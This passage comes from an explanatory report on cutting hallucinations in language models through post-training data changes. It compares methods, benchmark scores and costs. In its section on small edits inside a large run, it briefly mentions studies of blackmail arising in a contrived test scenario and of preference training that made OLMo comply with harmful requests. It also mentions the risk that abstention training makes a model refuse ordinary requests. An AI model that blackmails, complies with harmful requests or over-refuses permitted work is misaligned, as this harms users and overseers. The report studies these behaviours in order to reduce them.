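Becker and colleagues conclude that more SFT data alone does not remove the problem. That conclusion is fair for this dataset, but Tülu 3 differs from Open Assistant in content as well as size. Training on random subsets of Tülu 3, from a few thousand examples up to the whole set, would isolate the effect of size.

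Alibaba's assistant refused almost as many biographies as Recall Rewrite did, but the ones it wrote contained an average of 24 true claims, compared with 10. It also made more false claims in total (about 4,000, compared with about 2,000) because it wrote so much more. The difference in FActScore between the two models was not statistically significant on either test. However, FActScore doesn't measure how much correct content a model gives, and Alibaba's assistant clearly gives more. Its 32-point lead on IFEval is also far too large to be chance.

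Becker and colleagues stress that the comparison with the official assistant is uncontrolled. Alibaba used more and different data and further training stages, and some test questions may have been in the training material. Alibaba has not released the data mixture or the version of the model saved after SFT, so outsiders can't find out which stage taught the model to refuse to write biographies of obscure people.

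For someone who just needs a 4-billion-parameter assistant, the official one is the better choice. The comparison doesn't show whether a small round of further training would improve it. ConfQA suggests it could, since Meta's researchers started from a fully post-trained Llama and still cut its errors, though the model also gave many fewer correct answers.

### How frontier models score

The strongest commercial models have had far more post-training than any of these. AA-Omniscience v1.1 is the October 2026 version of the benchmark that penalises wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis's standings from the start of November 2026, different models lead on different scores.

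| Place | Net Score | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gemini 4 Carbon: 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort: 68 | Gemini 4 Argon: 4 |
| Second | Claude Opus 5.5: 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, next setting down: 67 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11 |
| Third | Claude Fable 5.1: 46 | Claude Opus 5.5: 66 | Command A+: 14 |

Net Score is correct minus wrong answers per 100 questions, so some unpublished figures can be calculated from the published ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68 questions in 100 right and 22 wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69% (22 of the 32 it didn't get right). Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Compared with Fable, Carbon gave up about one correct answer for every two errors it avoided, which is a good trade unless errors do little harm.

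Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on Net Score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The 4% rate is impressive, but it is low in large part because the model declined to answer some questions.

Even so, frontier models have improved. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, only three of their 36 models scored above zero. The leading score is now 54, even though the current version is harder. Models probably didn't improve by memorising the public questions. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991).

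Post-training alone doesn't explain these scores. A model needs knowledge stored in its parameters to get 68% of the questions right, and it gains most of that knowledge in pretraining. Post-training has more influence on how the model responds to the other 32%, but the leaderboard compares finished models that differ in both pretraining and post-training.

### What developers say about the cause

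Developers regularly announce that a new model is more factual. OpenAI promises "a significant step up on factuality and coding" in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026). Its safety document for the model, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has sections on hallucinations and on cases flagged by users.

An earlier announcement shows how hard such claims are to interpret. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims in internal tests and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. But OpenAI also designed the model to respond more directly, and more direct responses may contain fewer claims.

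OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does correct for length on a health benchmark, where it penalizes long responses because they have more chances to earn points. Counts of hallucinated claims would need the opposite correction.

The same document describes the training of GPT-5.6 only in general terms. The data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users and human trainers, and the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It gives no figures for data or computation and does not link any part of the training to fewer hallucinations, so a developer can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a few thousand targeted examples, a new reward, more pretraining or all three.

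### Small edits inside a large run

A developer who controls a large training run can change a few thousand examples within it, much as Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel replaced 13% of a general mixture with questions about invented terms. Two research teams have studied how to choose such changes, though neither studied hallucination directly.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from RL. However, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) found that deleting the SFT examples that display a bad behaviour often doesn't remove the behaviour.

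The researchers studied three traits, including "date confusion", in which Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. In separate runs, they trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, paired with either answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro or the original OLMo answers, which came from two other models. Date confusion appeared after training on Gemini's answers but largely disappeared with the OLMo answers, so the cause was mainly the model that wrote the answers (the teacher), not the prompts.

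They then looked for a smaller cause. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. The researchers compared several ways of handling these examples:

- When they kept Gemini's answers everywhere else but used OLMo's for these 734, the date confusion went away.
- When they used Gemini's answers only for these 734, the date confusion appeared.
- When they deleted the 734 examples and kept Gemini's other answers, almost nothing changed.

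They found much the same for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, where the 540 important examples involved role-play. They suspect that related behaviour in the remaining examples has a similar effect once the obvious ones are removed. The replacement answers work better because they show the model what to do instead.

Gekhman and colleagues' results on hallucination fit this explanation. When training was stopped early, removing the examples with unknown facts made little difference, while changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know" greatly raised precision. For reducing hallucination with a large SFT set, it is therefore probably better to replace the answers to unfamiliar questions than to delete those examples.

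Caution is warranted because Google DeepMind tested runs of 10,000 prompts rather than a full production run. The third trait, whether the student expressed distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended on the prompts and hardly at all on the teacher. A new teacher can also pass on unwanted traits of its own, and its answers may contain facts the student doesn't know, which is the problem Recall Rewrite was meant to solve.

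The other study used OLMo's preference data. Preference training had improved OLMo's general abilities but made it comply more often with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. According to a September 2026 account by Ai2, the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. Goodfire then tested whether changing such pairs could restore the refusals without losing the general gains.

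Goodfire's method predicts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen before training, so it can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. One was that the model became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

The method might also explain the OLMo results above. DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse to write far more biographies, while preference training made OLMo refuse fewer harmful requests. Different preference pairs may have caused the two changes. If so, a developer could strengthen the pairs that train the model to admit ignorance and correct those that train it to comply with harmful requests. Developers outside Ai2 can try this only because the institute published the individual pairs.

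### What each route costs

The routes differ less in the price of training than in who can use them and how much work has to be repeated.

| Route | Training examples | Labelling | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfQA | 3,000 | One answer per question, graded by a larger model | New answers and grades |
| Recall Rewrite | 3,468 | Ten short answers for each of 39,853 claims, then judging and editing | New answers, judgments and edits |
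| HypoTermInstruct | 8,961 in a mixture of 68,856 | Larger models write questions and answers once | New training on the same data |
| RL with retrieved documents (Chen and colleagues) | At least 8,000 requests | Up to ten web pages per request, and a check of every response during training | New responses and checks |
| Edits inside a large run | A few per cent of the data | New answers or pairs, and trial runs to choose them | New trial runs |
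| Full post-training | Hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, plus SFT and RL data | Answers, pairs and rewards for every skill | The whole sequence |

Recall Rewrite reports its costs in the most detail. Becker and colleagues paid $44 for GPT-5-mini, including $27.64 to write the probing questions. They trained each model on a single Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. Five passes through the data come to at most 18 million tokens, which probably takes about an hour on that chip for a 4-billion-parameter model.

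A developer who changed models could reuse much of the labelling, because the claims and probing questions come from the human answers. Judging the new model's answers and editing the training data again would cost about $14. The first model's results can't simply be carried over, because two models may lack different facts even when the filter removes similar numbers of claims (8,199 for Qwen and 7,685 for OLMo). Cheng and colleagues found that labels based on another model's knowledge led to far fewer correct answers.

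At the same rate, editing a million answers would cost about $13,000 for GPT-5-mini and require the base model to answer some 115 million questions. A large developer could afford this, but Becker and colleagues think that large instruction datasets will need a cheaper way to estimate what the model knows. Good probing questions are also harder to write for answers that combine many facts with several steps of reasoning.

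None of these figures covers all the training that goes into a finished assistant. ConfQA needed little training because Meta had already post-trained Llama, and Recall Rewrite needed little partly because it produced a much less capable assistant than the official one. For a team without the resources for full post-training, the realistic choice is usually between using a finished assistant as it is and adding a small round of training.

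Editing the data in a large post-training run takes few new examples, but finding the right ones requires repeated training. Google DeepMind tried five ways of selecting prompts and trained four models for most of them. The method is also limited to people who have the original data and can rerun the training, which for most leading models means the developer.

Every route requires new regression tests after each change, and a large developer has an advantage here too. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. From these, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The same procedure could measure how often a model trained to abstain refuses ordinary requests for jokes or code. A small team without such records would have to collect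 a realistic sample of requests itself.
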